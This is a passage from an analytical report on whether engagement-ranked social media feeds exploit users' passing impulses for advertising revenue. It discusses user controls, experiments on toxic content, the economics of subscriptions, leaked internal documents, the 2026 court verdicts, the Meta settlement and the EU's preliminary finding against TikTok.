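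A button to signal disinterest shortens the horizon because the listener no longer has to refuse every song. With the session lengths given earlier, they can accept the singer just under 40% of the time and press the button as well. If pressing it takes away 0.2 units, the first recommendation gives them about 0.4 × 8 − 0.2 = 3 units instead of nothing. The sacrifice falls from 8 units to 5, which shortens the horizon from 5 recommendations to 3.5.

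The model leaves out present bias, which would make steering harder. A listener who gives every later benefit half its weight, as in Laibson's example, would need eight further recommendations, rather than four, to break even. Each session in the model also starts from scratch, so a listener in the minority has to make the sacrifice again each time.

Users in the model also know what each item is worth to them and can work out how the platform will respond. Actual users have less information. Someone who has refused three songs and sees no change cannot tell whether two more refusals would make a difference or the platform isn't responding at all, and may reasonably give up.

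### Profiles that users can edit

A platform could show users what it has inferred about them and let them correct it, so that they don't have to guess. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that does this through Instagram's "Your Algorithm" and "Tune Your Explore" pages. A language model reads a user's recent activity and proposes interests in plain words, such as "Painting". The software checks these against the user's history and displays a selection. Users can add or remove interests, and their edits override anything the system infers later.

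In a review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of 7,261 displayed interests as accurate. Among the interests they rejected, 41% reflected content they had viewed without interest, and 29% reflected interests that had been transient. If those shares hold for all the inaccurate entries, about 8% of displayed interests were things people had watched without interest or cared about only briefly. A transient interest could be a one-off need, like shopping for a pram, so this figure does not measure transient bias. The review does show that a platform can record passing behaviour as a lasting interest, and that users can recognise the error when they see it.

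The figure probably understates the problem. The system displays an interest only if at least three events in the user's history support it. This removes some errors, but one evening's viewing could supply all three events. The interests it kept matched only 54.4% of the events in users' histories, so users had no label to inspect for nearly half of what they did. Someone who watches celebrity gossip every night might also call that label accurate even if they wish they watched less of it.

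Edits affect the feed. On average, 79.6% of the interests a user added were followed by a matching video later the same day. When the researchers switched off every part of the system that responds to added interests, the share matched the same day fell by 33.5 percentage points on a slightly narrower measure, which suggests that a little under half of new interests would have received a matching video anyway.

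The evidence is less impressive for removing a passing interest. Meta tested an improved filter that also demotes content similar to what the user has removed. It reduced same-day reappearances of removed interests by 11.8% compared with the existing filter, so removed interests can still come back within hours.

People's reactions to the videos they had asked for were mixed:

| Reaction | Videos matching an interest the user had added | Other recommended videos |
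|---|---|---|
| Liked the video | 11.55% | 9.90% |
| Positive taps on content controls for each negative one | 6.44 | 2.95 |
| Skipped within three seconds | 1.6 percentage points more often | baseline |
| Viewing time per video | 10% less | baseline |

A feed that ranked only by viewing time would tend to demote these videos, although users had requested the topics and liked the videos more often. The comparison was not randomised, and the requested videos may have been shorter or on different subjects. Still, it is consistent with the idea that watch time and stated preferences can favour different videos.

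The system also counts how much a user has recently seen of each interest, and holds back further videos on that interest when the count is high. In a six-day randomised test, a faster, recalibrated version produced a 15.4% reduction in Meta's measure of days when one interest flooded the feed. Counting exposure could help with Firullo's problem, because it takes account of the pattern of videos as well as each single video. It would miss her case if the software treated dieting and fitness as separate interests, and the same number of food videos could be harmless for a keen cook but harmful for someone with an eating disorder.

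Other platforms offer narrower controls. TikTok lets users refresh their feed and filter out keywords, and YouTube lets them delete videos from their watch history. The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Switching between this feed and the ordinary one lets users roughly compare what they see with and without profiling, which they otherwise cannot do.

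However, Moehring and colleagues write that only a fraction of users adopt controls of any kind, and that alternative feeds are often hard to find and understand. Better placement helps, and they suggest offering choices at sign-up or after a major change to the feed. Someone scrolling in a bad mood at midnight probably won't open a settings menu, so a control would help them most if they had set it earlier, like the time limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment.

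### Ranking by values

An interest profile covers topics, but a person might want to read about politics without the contempt that often comes with it. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people rank their feeds by the same 19 values that Epstein and colleagues used in their study of X. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, and the system combines these ratings with the user's weights to score the post. Someone who gives "caring" a high weight and "dominance" a negative one would see more posts about helping people and fewer about defeating opponents.

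In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people saw their own Twitter feed and a version ranked by values, both unlabelled, and tried to identify which was which. They could tell the feeds apart, but found it harder when they had combined several values. The difficulty levelled off as they added more.

Ranking by engagement is a poor substitute for ranking by the values people choose. Across 188 feeds re-ranked by those values, the new order had almost no relationship to the old one. The average Kendall's τ was 0.06, on a scale from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Ignoring ties, only about 53% of pairs of posts stayed in the same order, compared with the 50% expected from a random shuffle.

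But recognising a feed that follows their settings doesn't show that users would be glad to use it for a month. They may also choose values they admire and then find the resulting feed dull. Ranking by stated preferences can also narrow a feed, as it did in the Twitter audit by removing posts from the other political side.

### Asking a few people and predicting the rest

Most users will never adjust a list of values, so platforms also ask some of them short questions, such as whether a post was worth their time. A model trained on the answers predicts how everyone else would answer, and the platform can add this prediction to the ranking score.

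In the worked example near the start, the friend's holiday photo scored 0.25 and the political jab 0.65. Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance that the user would call the photo worth their time and a 30% chance for the jab. The photo then ranks first if the survey term has a weight above about 1.3. If the model instead predicts 50% for the jab, the weight has to be above 4. Small errors in predicting survey answers can therefore decide the order, and platforms have far fewer of these answers than clicks to train on.

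Moehring and colleagues acknowledge that survey data is scarce and may be biased. If people caught up in an argument rarely stop to answer surveys, the platform has to infer their views from the answers of calmer users who behaved similarly. Surveys therefore reduce the platform's reliance on behavioural data, but the platform still needs that data to fill in missing answers.

*Better Feeds* also recommends giving more weight to signals that are deliberate, take effort or have a clear meaning. It lists deliberate signals such as long comments, but acknowledges in a footnote that people sometimes rant at length. The angry replies on X suggest that this exception is important. Survey answers and settings are safer because people use them to tell the platform directly what they want.

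### Return visits and breaks

A platform can also try to work out what users value from when they come back, as Agarwal and colleagues' method does. This needs no survey answers, but as described earlier, an unwanted daily habit would count as satisfaction.

Suggested breaks rely on a related idea, that constant use wears out a person's interest. Many platforms let users schedule reminders to stop scrolling. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, designed a system that chooses the timing itself. They borrowed equations that ecologists use for predators and prey, with use of the app as the predator and the user's interest as the prey:

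change in use = −αλ + βzλ(1 − p)

change in interest = γz(1 − z) − δzλ(1 − p)

Here λ is how often the user asks for another item, z is their interest on a scale from 0 to 1, and p is the share of requests that the platform answers with a suggestion to take a break. Good recommendations increase use at a rate β, while use declines on its own at a rate α. Interest recovers at a rate γ, and use depletes it at a rate δ. If the platform never suggests a break, heavy use depletes the user's interest, use drops, and interest recovers. These swings shrink until use and interest settle at steady levels.

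If α is 0.2, β is 0.8, and γ and δ are equal, then without breaks interest settles at 0.25 and the rate of requests at 0.75. If half of all requests lead to a suggested break, interest settles at 0.5 and requests at 1. The user turns to the app a third more often but sees 0.5 items per unit of time, down from 0.75. In these equations, breaks raise the rate of requests only if β is more than twice α, so a platform with mediocre recommendations gains nothing from them.

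Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method for scheduling break suggestions on simulated users built from two real datasets. It did much better than short-sighted alternatives and often came close to the best possible schedule. They did not test it on people, who may dismiss the suggestions. The system is designed to sustain long-term engagement, so it times breaks to preserve the user's interest in the app, and the user may want to stop at other times.

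### Comparing users over a year

A platform that cannot identify any one person's impulses could still find out whether its feed serves people badly on average. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run holdout experiments, in which a group of users keeps the existing design for at least 12 months while everyone else receives the changes. The company would compare the groups on how many people still use the platform, how satisfied they are, and measures such as well-being. It would publish the results, and an independent auditor would check them.

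Long holdouts are feasible. Meta has withheld advertisements from some users for years, and Twitter did the same with personalised feeds. Long holdouts could reveal slow effects that shorter tests miss. The auditor is needed partly because a company could neglect the software that serves the holdout group, which would make its new design look better than it is.

The proposed comparison tests this year's feed against last year's, so it would not show that the feeds reinforce passing impulses if both do so to the same extent. To detect that, a platform would have to assign some users to a feed that does not rank by engagement. Moehring and colleagues separately recommend that every platform offer a feed designed for users' long-term value, which could serve as the comparison if the company assigned people to it at random.

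## Whether advertising revenue is the reason

A company that compared its feeds for a year, and found that engagement ranking served people badly, would still have to decide what to do about it. According to part 5 of the claim, platforms let their feeds reinforce passing impulses because engagement earns advertising money. That could mean three different things:

| Reading | What the company does | Evidence that would support it |
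|---|---|---|
| Intent | Sets out to exploit anger, low mood or craving | A plan or instruction to find people in such states and keep them scrolling |
| Acceptance | Knows that its feed exploits these states and leaves it alone because a change would cost money | A warning from staff, followed by a decision to reject or delay a fix for the sake of engagement or revenue |
| Side effect | Picks a measure such as watch time for ordinary reasons and doesn't notice the result | Signs that the effect surprised staff, or the same effect in services without advertising |

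A company that knows about a problem hasn't necessarily accepted it, because it may be working on a fix. Different readings can also fit the same company at different times. A side effect becomes an accepted one if staff notice it and managers do nothing.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, even a platform run only to help its users can end up with a feed they find hard to stop scrolling, so advertising isn't needed to produce the problem. But ad revenue could still explain why a company that has noticed the problem doesn't fix it.

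### What toxic posts earn

Advertising revenue can be the reason algorithms reinforce users' transient biases only if content that appeals to people's impulses earns more than other content. One of the researchers who ran the best test of this wrote in ProMarket (2025) that hostile posts might hold people's attention despite being unpleasant.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested this on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements aimed at American adults. Everyone installed a browser extension that recorded their activity for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic text from 391 of them without telling them. The extension hid a post, comment or reply if its software estimated that as few as three in ten people would call it toxic,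 meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. It hid about 7% of what the platforms sent, usually within half a second, and the average toxicity of what people saw fell by 73%.

| Change per person per day | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −1.3 minutes (9%) | not significant | −0.6 minutes (7%) |
| Advertisements shown | −2.3 (27%) | −0.6 (6%, weak evidence) | not measured |
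| Advertisements clicked | −0.04 (19%) | −0.06 (20%) | not measured |
| Comment sections opened | −0.6 (24%) | −0.6 (13%) | not measured |

The extension hid very few advertisements, and the researchers counted the few it did hide as shown. Facebook users saw fewer advertisements because they scrolled less. People clicked on the same proportion of the advertisements they saw, so the loss came from people seeing fewer of them.

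At the 2022 American price of $6.72 per thousand showings, 2.3 fewer advertisements a day for six weeks cost Facebook only about 65 cents per user. If 100 million people reacted in the same way all year, the loss would be about $560 million. Facebook could make this up if advertisers paid over a third more per showing to appear in a cleaner feed, but there is little sign that they would. Many advertisers complained about brand safety after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. The price of a thousand showings there fell from $1.75 to $0.68 the following year, but it had risen to $2.23 by 2024.

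Competition strengthens the incentive. People whose feeds had toxic content removed spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. That is about four-fifths of the time the three platforms lost in total, although the estimate of Twitter's loss is very uncertain. If only one platform removes toxic posts, much of the time it loses may therefore go to rivals, where its users may still read toxic posts.

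### Whether curiosity is an impulse

These results show that toxic posts hold people's attention, but not whether people want them. The researchers studied this in a separate online experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%. Doing so took time and earned them nothing, so the researchers attribute the clicks to curiosity.

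The participants then said how much they would have to be paid to read similar posts in a future task. They seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, although the evidence is only suggestive. Swearing didn't change the amount they asked for, and they found the profane post more entertaining than a milder version. People may therefore click on hateful posts that, on reflection, they would rather not read. The results don't show this conflict for profane posts, so a platform that showed more of them wouldn't obviously be exploiting anyone. The abstract of the paper's 2026 revision, by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, keeps the finding on curiosity but no longer mentions welfare.

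Curiosity about a fight in the comments passes within minutes, so it is closer to a transient bias than the political attitudes in the previous experiments. But the field experiment detected no change in participants' well-being without the toxic posts, or in what they would pay to keep the extension for another month. Only about half of the participants answered those questions, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

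The main result is also less certain than the table suggests. An index combining all the engagement measures fell by a small amount, 0.054 standard deviations, and the fall is significant only at the 10% level under a more cautious method of calculating uncertainty. The participants were heavy desktop users, and the extension didn't work on their phones.

One detail fits poorly with part 3 of the claim. The treated group could not respond to toxic posts on their computers for six weeks, so a feed that learns quickly from behaviour should have begun to send them fewer. But the average toxicity of what the platforms sent them stayed the same as for the control group. This may be because they could still respond on their phones and much of the text came from comment sections.

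### Feeds without personalisation

Switching off engagement ranking is another way to estimate its value. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment that replaced some users' personalised feeds with randomly chosen posts for a month on a TikTok-like platform in India. Their total time online fell by 35%, and those with the greatest interest in toxic posts shared 34% fewer of them.

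In the study, the platform lost advertising income because people used it less when their feed was random. For each rupee lost, the average user saw 2.5 fewer toxic posts. Control users saw 19 toxic posts a month. However, for people who had previously seen the fewest toxic posts, personalisation both earned the platform more and reduced their exposure. They saw about three more toxic posts with the random feed than they would have with personalisation, because the random feed didn't take their tastes into account.

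Instagram's figures are larger. Its head, Adam Mosseri, told Australian reporters in September 2026 that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction also drops steeply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). The Australian government was then consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. Mosseri argued that without ranking, posts from companies, brands and publishers crowd out everything else.

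In the earlier invented example, a user who scrolls past 200 posts a day brings in 10 cents. If that fell to 100 posts, the platform would lose 5 cents a day per user, unless it showed more advertisements per post. Instagram therefore has a strong financial reason to keep its ranking. Constantin objects that the bill's supporters want the outcome Mosseri warns about, because they regard time on the platform as the harm.

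That reply addresses the fall in engagement but not the fall in satisfaction. If ranking held people only through impulses they regretted, removing it should not make them less satisfied. People probably also wanted some of the use they lost. If self-control problems accounted for 31% of Instagram use, as in the *Digital Addiction* model, someone who cut their use from 100 minutes to 50 would lose at least 19 minutes they had wanted.

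Mosseri's figures are hard to interpret. "As much as" gives only the top of a range, and his press briefing remark leaves out how long people used the chronological feed and when the company asked them about it. Someone might be bored at first but glad of the extra sleep after a few weeks. The two feeds also differed in more than ranking, because a feed limited to followed accounts has no recommended posts from strangers. Constantin adds that brands post so often because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, users only slightly preferred the ranked feed, though that was a different platform and people rated individual tweets.

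Instagram users can already see a chronological feed by choosing "Following", according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, notes that platforms have often said people claim to prefer chronological feeds but engage with them less. We would see this pattern if people's stated preferences were insincere, but also if their engagement were impulsive.

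### Advertising compared with subscriptions

If advertising revenue leads platforms to reinforce users' transient biases, platforms with a different source of income should behave differently. Users of an advertising platform give it attention instead of money. *Essays on Economics of Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2025) studies how platforms in effect set the amount of attention they require through the number of advertisements they show.

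Kleinberg and colleagues' formulas leave out income, but it is simple to add. Their starting feed gives a user 5 items per session and a utility of 2 when moreishness, p, is zero. Suppose, using invented prices, that utility is measured in money, each item earns 0.1 from advertising, and a subscriber will pay up to what a session is worth to them.

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Advertising income | Most a subscriber would pay | Income from both |
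|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The advertising platform earns most from a feed that is worth nothing to its user, while the subscription platform earns most from one with no moreishness (p = 0). A platform with both kinds of income would also choose p = 0, because each unwanted item brings in 0.1 from advertisers but lowers what the subscriber would pay by 1, the value of the time it takes.

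A platform that could charge users what the feed is worth to them would gain from showing an unwanted post only if the post earned more from advertising than the user's time was worth. At $5 per thousand ad showings and one ad for every ten posts, a post earns 0.05 cents on average. That is worth about a third of a second to someone who values their time at $5 an hour, so almost any unwanted post takes time worth more than the post earns. A platform that relies on advertising loses no money from this wasted time until the user leaves.

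The model is too favourable to subscriptions in one respect, because it assumes that subscribers know what they are getting. People who underestimate how long they will scroll will overpay for a moreish feed. The company then has no reason to make the feed less moreish, although a fixed monthly fee also gives it no reason to make it more so.

Subscriptions also don't solve the measurement problem. A company that wants people to renew still has to guess which items they value, and it will probably guess from what they watch. Netflix, for example, can't tell from a subscription alone whether users would rather have the highbrow films they save or the lowbrow ones they stream.

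Advertising is not the only kind of income that rewards overuse. The drama series in Bao's study sold its episodes for tokens, so every unplanned episode brought in money. In the model, the incentive depends on whether the company earns more each time the user consumes another item, as it does with advertising and payment per episode but not with a flat fee.

### When more engagement earns less

The link between engagement and profit is weaker over long periods. In 2015 the Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang described experiments in which they showed different groups of search users different numbers of advertisements for a long time, then showed everyone the same number and compared how often each group clicked. People who had seen too many advertisements, or poor ones, had learned to ignore them. Based on these results, Google halved the number of advertisements on its mobile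 search pages, expecting to earn more in the long run.

This evidence is old and comes from search pages, where people arrive with a question. It also concerns the number of advertisements rather than the choice of posts. But it does show that a company that depends on advertising can give up immediate income once it has measured the later cost. Facebook's notifications experiment, mentioned earlier, also showed an early gain followed by a later loss. Facebook's demotion of borderline nudity raised interactions by up to 2%, so a less provocative feed can sometimes increase engagement.

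Northwestern University (2026) compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, and a feed that the researchers designed to limit the influence of extreme users. The third feed ranked posts lower if they came from the most prolific users or were likely to be toxic, and ranked posts higher if they were likely to lead to constructive discussion. Over two months and about 20 million posts, it reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

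This is compatible with the toxic-content experiment. Users could enjoy a calmer feed just as much and still open fewer comment sections, scroll less and see fewer advertisements, so the platform would lose revenue. A company that tracked only revenue would reject the change, while one that also tracked enjoyment would have to decide how much revenue to give up.

### Advertisements aimed at moods

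The clearest evidence of intent would be a system that detects users' moods in order to target advertising at them. In 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document, written for an advertiser, which described how the company could tell from young people's activity when they felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook replied that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used it to target advertisements.

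Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, testified to a US Senate committee in April 2025 that the company could identify teenage girls who had just deleted a selfie, and that it let advertisers show them ads for beauty products at that moment. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, called her testimony false.

If Wynn-Williams is right, Meta deliberately exploited users' passing states for advertising money. But the practice she described affects which advertisements people see, while the claim here is about which posts a feed recommends, and a company could do one without the other. The ranking systems described earlier don't need a list of vulnerable moments, because they respond to recent behaviour of any kind.

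### What staff knew

Internal documents support the claim that companies accepted compulsive use more than the claim that they intended it. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quotes the line "We're basically pushers" from an internal Instagram message that also refers to users "binging". At least one employee evidently saw heavy use as compulsive. But a single remark, which may have been a grim joke, doesn't establish what managers decided or why.

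The files that Frances Haugen leaked are better evidence because they record a decision. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Facebook staff had reduced the boost for posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares, but only for civic and health topics, and that they proposed extending the change to other topics. According to a memo from April 2020, Mark Zuckerberg was reluctant to do this, and the company would not launch the wider change if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions", Facebook's main measure of engagement at the time.

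This comes close to what the acceptance reading requires, because staff had identified a harm and had a remedy, and the chief executive would accept the remedy only if it didn't reduce engagement much. However, the harm was the spread of misinformation and divisive posts, which overlaps with the exploitation of anger but isn't the same. The memo also refers to engagement and not to revenue, and a manager who sincerely believed that interactions were good for people might have set the same condition.

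In other cases, companies fixed the problem. For example, Facebook reduced the weight of reshares in 2020, and X changed how it treated replies in July 2026. Neither case shows a company that would do anything for engagement, but both companies knew about the problem before they acted, so it is fair to say they accepted it in the meantime.

### The verdicts of March 2026

Courts have examined these companies more closely than outside researchers can, but mostly on questions other than ranking. A Los Angeles jury returned the most important verdict on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court as KGM, said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants.

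The jury found that both companies were negligent in the design or operation of their platforms and that this was a substantial factor in harming her, according to Education Week (2026). It also found that each company knew its platform could be dangerous to minors and failed to warn adequately. It awarded $3 million in damages and another $3 million in punitive damages. In California, punitive damages require malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. Such disregard is fairly close to acceptance and doesn't require a plan to harm anyone.

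The verdict is weak evidence about recommendation itself, because "design or operation" covers everything from autoplay to notifications, and the jury did not have to decide how much of the harm came from the choice of videos. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) explains that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects companies from liability for what other people post. KGM's lawyers therefore concentrated on features such as autoplay, which they argued lead to longer and less intentional use. Arguing that the ranking had shown her harmful posts would have come much closer to holding the companies liable for the posts themselves.

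Meta and YouTube questioned throughout the trial whether the evidence fell within that protected area. YouTube also argued that it isn't a social media platform. The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, denied both companies a new trial in early June, and both filed notices of appeal in July. One plaintiff's case can't show how a feed affects users in general, but this was a test case, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that thousands of other cases are pending.

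A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had misled users about the safety of its platforms, in a case that centred on child sexual exploitation, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Misleading the public about a danger suggests that a company knew of it. But the verdict concerns what Meta told people about safety, and does not support the claim that its feeds pick up passing moods.

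### The states' case against Meta

The trial that opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026 centred on Meta's business model. Attorneys general from California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of 29 to try their claims under consumer protection law, and all 29 accused Meta of illegally collecting children's data. Meta had tried to end the case before trial, but a court denied it summary judgment in June and its appeal over Section 230 was dismissed in August (Office of the California Attorney General, 2026). These rulings allowed the case to be heard but did not decide whether the states were right.

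Oman Observer's *Meta on trial over claims it addicted children to social media* reports that Megan O'Neill, a deputy attorney general for California, told the jury that Meta's business depended on getting people hooked, keeping them on its apps and collecting their data, while concealing the truth from the public. This was an allegation about Meta's intent. Law360's *'Profits Won'* reports that Meta defended its safety practices as the best in the industry.

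Nobody ruled on which side was right. The jury was only advisory, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, was to make the final decision, according to Tech Policy Press. On 26 August, eight days into the trial, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle the claims of 47 states, as PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports. Gonzalez Rogers suspended the trial and entered the judgment the same day. Meta denies the allegations, and companies settle for many reasons, including the cost and risk of continuing, so the payment isn't evidence that the states were right about Meta's motives.

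The terms suggest what the states thought worth changing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and a ban on notifications at night and during school hours. Meta must also hide the number of likes from these users. Only one main term deals directly with recommendation, and it gives users under 18 the option of a non-personalised feed. They can keep the ranked feed, and the settlement does not require Meta to rank by anything other than engagement.

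The night-time block is still a sensible remedy for a transient bias because it prevents use when people are likely to be tired and impulsive, and nobody has to work out which clicks were impulses. It resembles the limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment, except that a parent, not the user, decides whether to lift it.

If other social media companies accept similar terms, the settlement's daily limit falls from two hours to one and its night-time block expands to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. This addresses the problem in the toxic-content experiment, where people moved to other sites when three platforms became less engaging. According to the Daily Journal, Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the payments that depend on other companies would ever come due, since those companies were not part of the case. She also worried that teenagers might get around the controls, and about those whose parents can't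 or won't supervise their accounts.

### The European Commission's case against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators address recommendation algorithms more directly. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, so the European Commission doesn't need to prove that a particular person was harmed.

In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design is addictive and breaks the Act. It named the highly personalised recommender system as a cause, alongside infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. In its view, TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of compulsive use and had disregarded signs of it, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. The Commission suggested that TikTok adapt the recommender and add effective breaks. TikTok rejected the findings as false.

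Of these cases, this one is the closest to the claim about feeds, but the finding is preliminary, and TikTok can respond before any decision. The Commission assessed the recommender together with other parts of the design and did not separate the effect of choosing the next video from the effect of playing it automatically. It also accused TikTok of disregarding warning signs, which amounts to accepting or neglecting a risk. The test under the Act is whether a company has dealt with a risk, so the Commission can find a breach without showing that TikTok set out to exploit anyone, or that it did so for advertising money.
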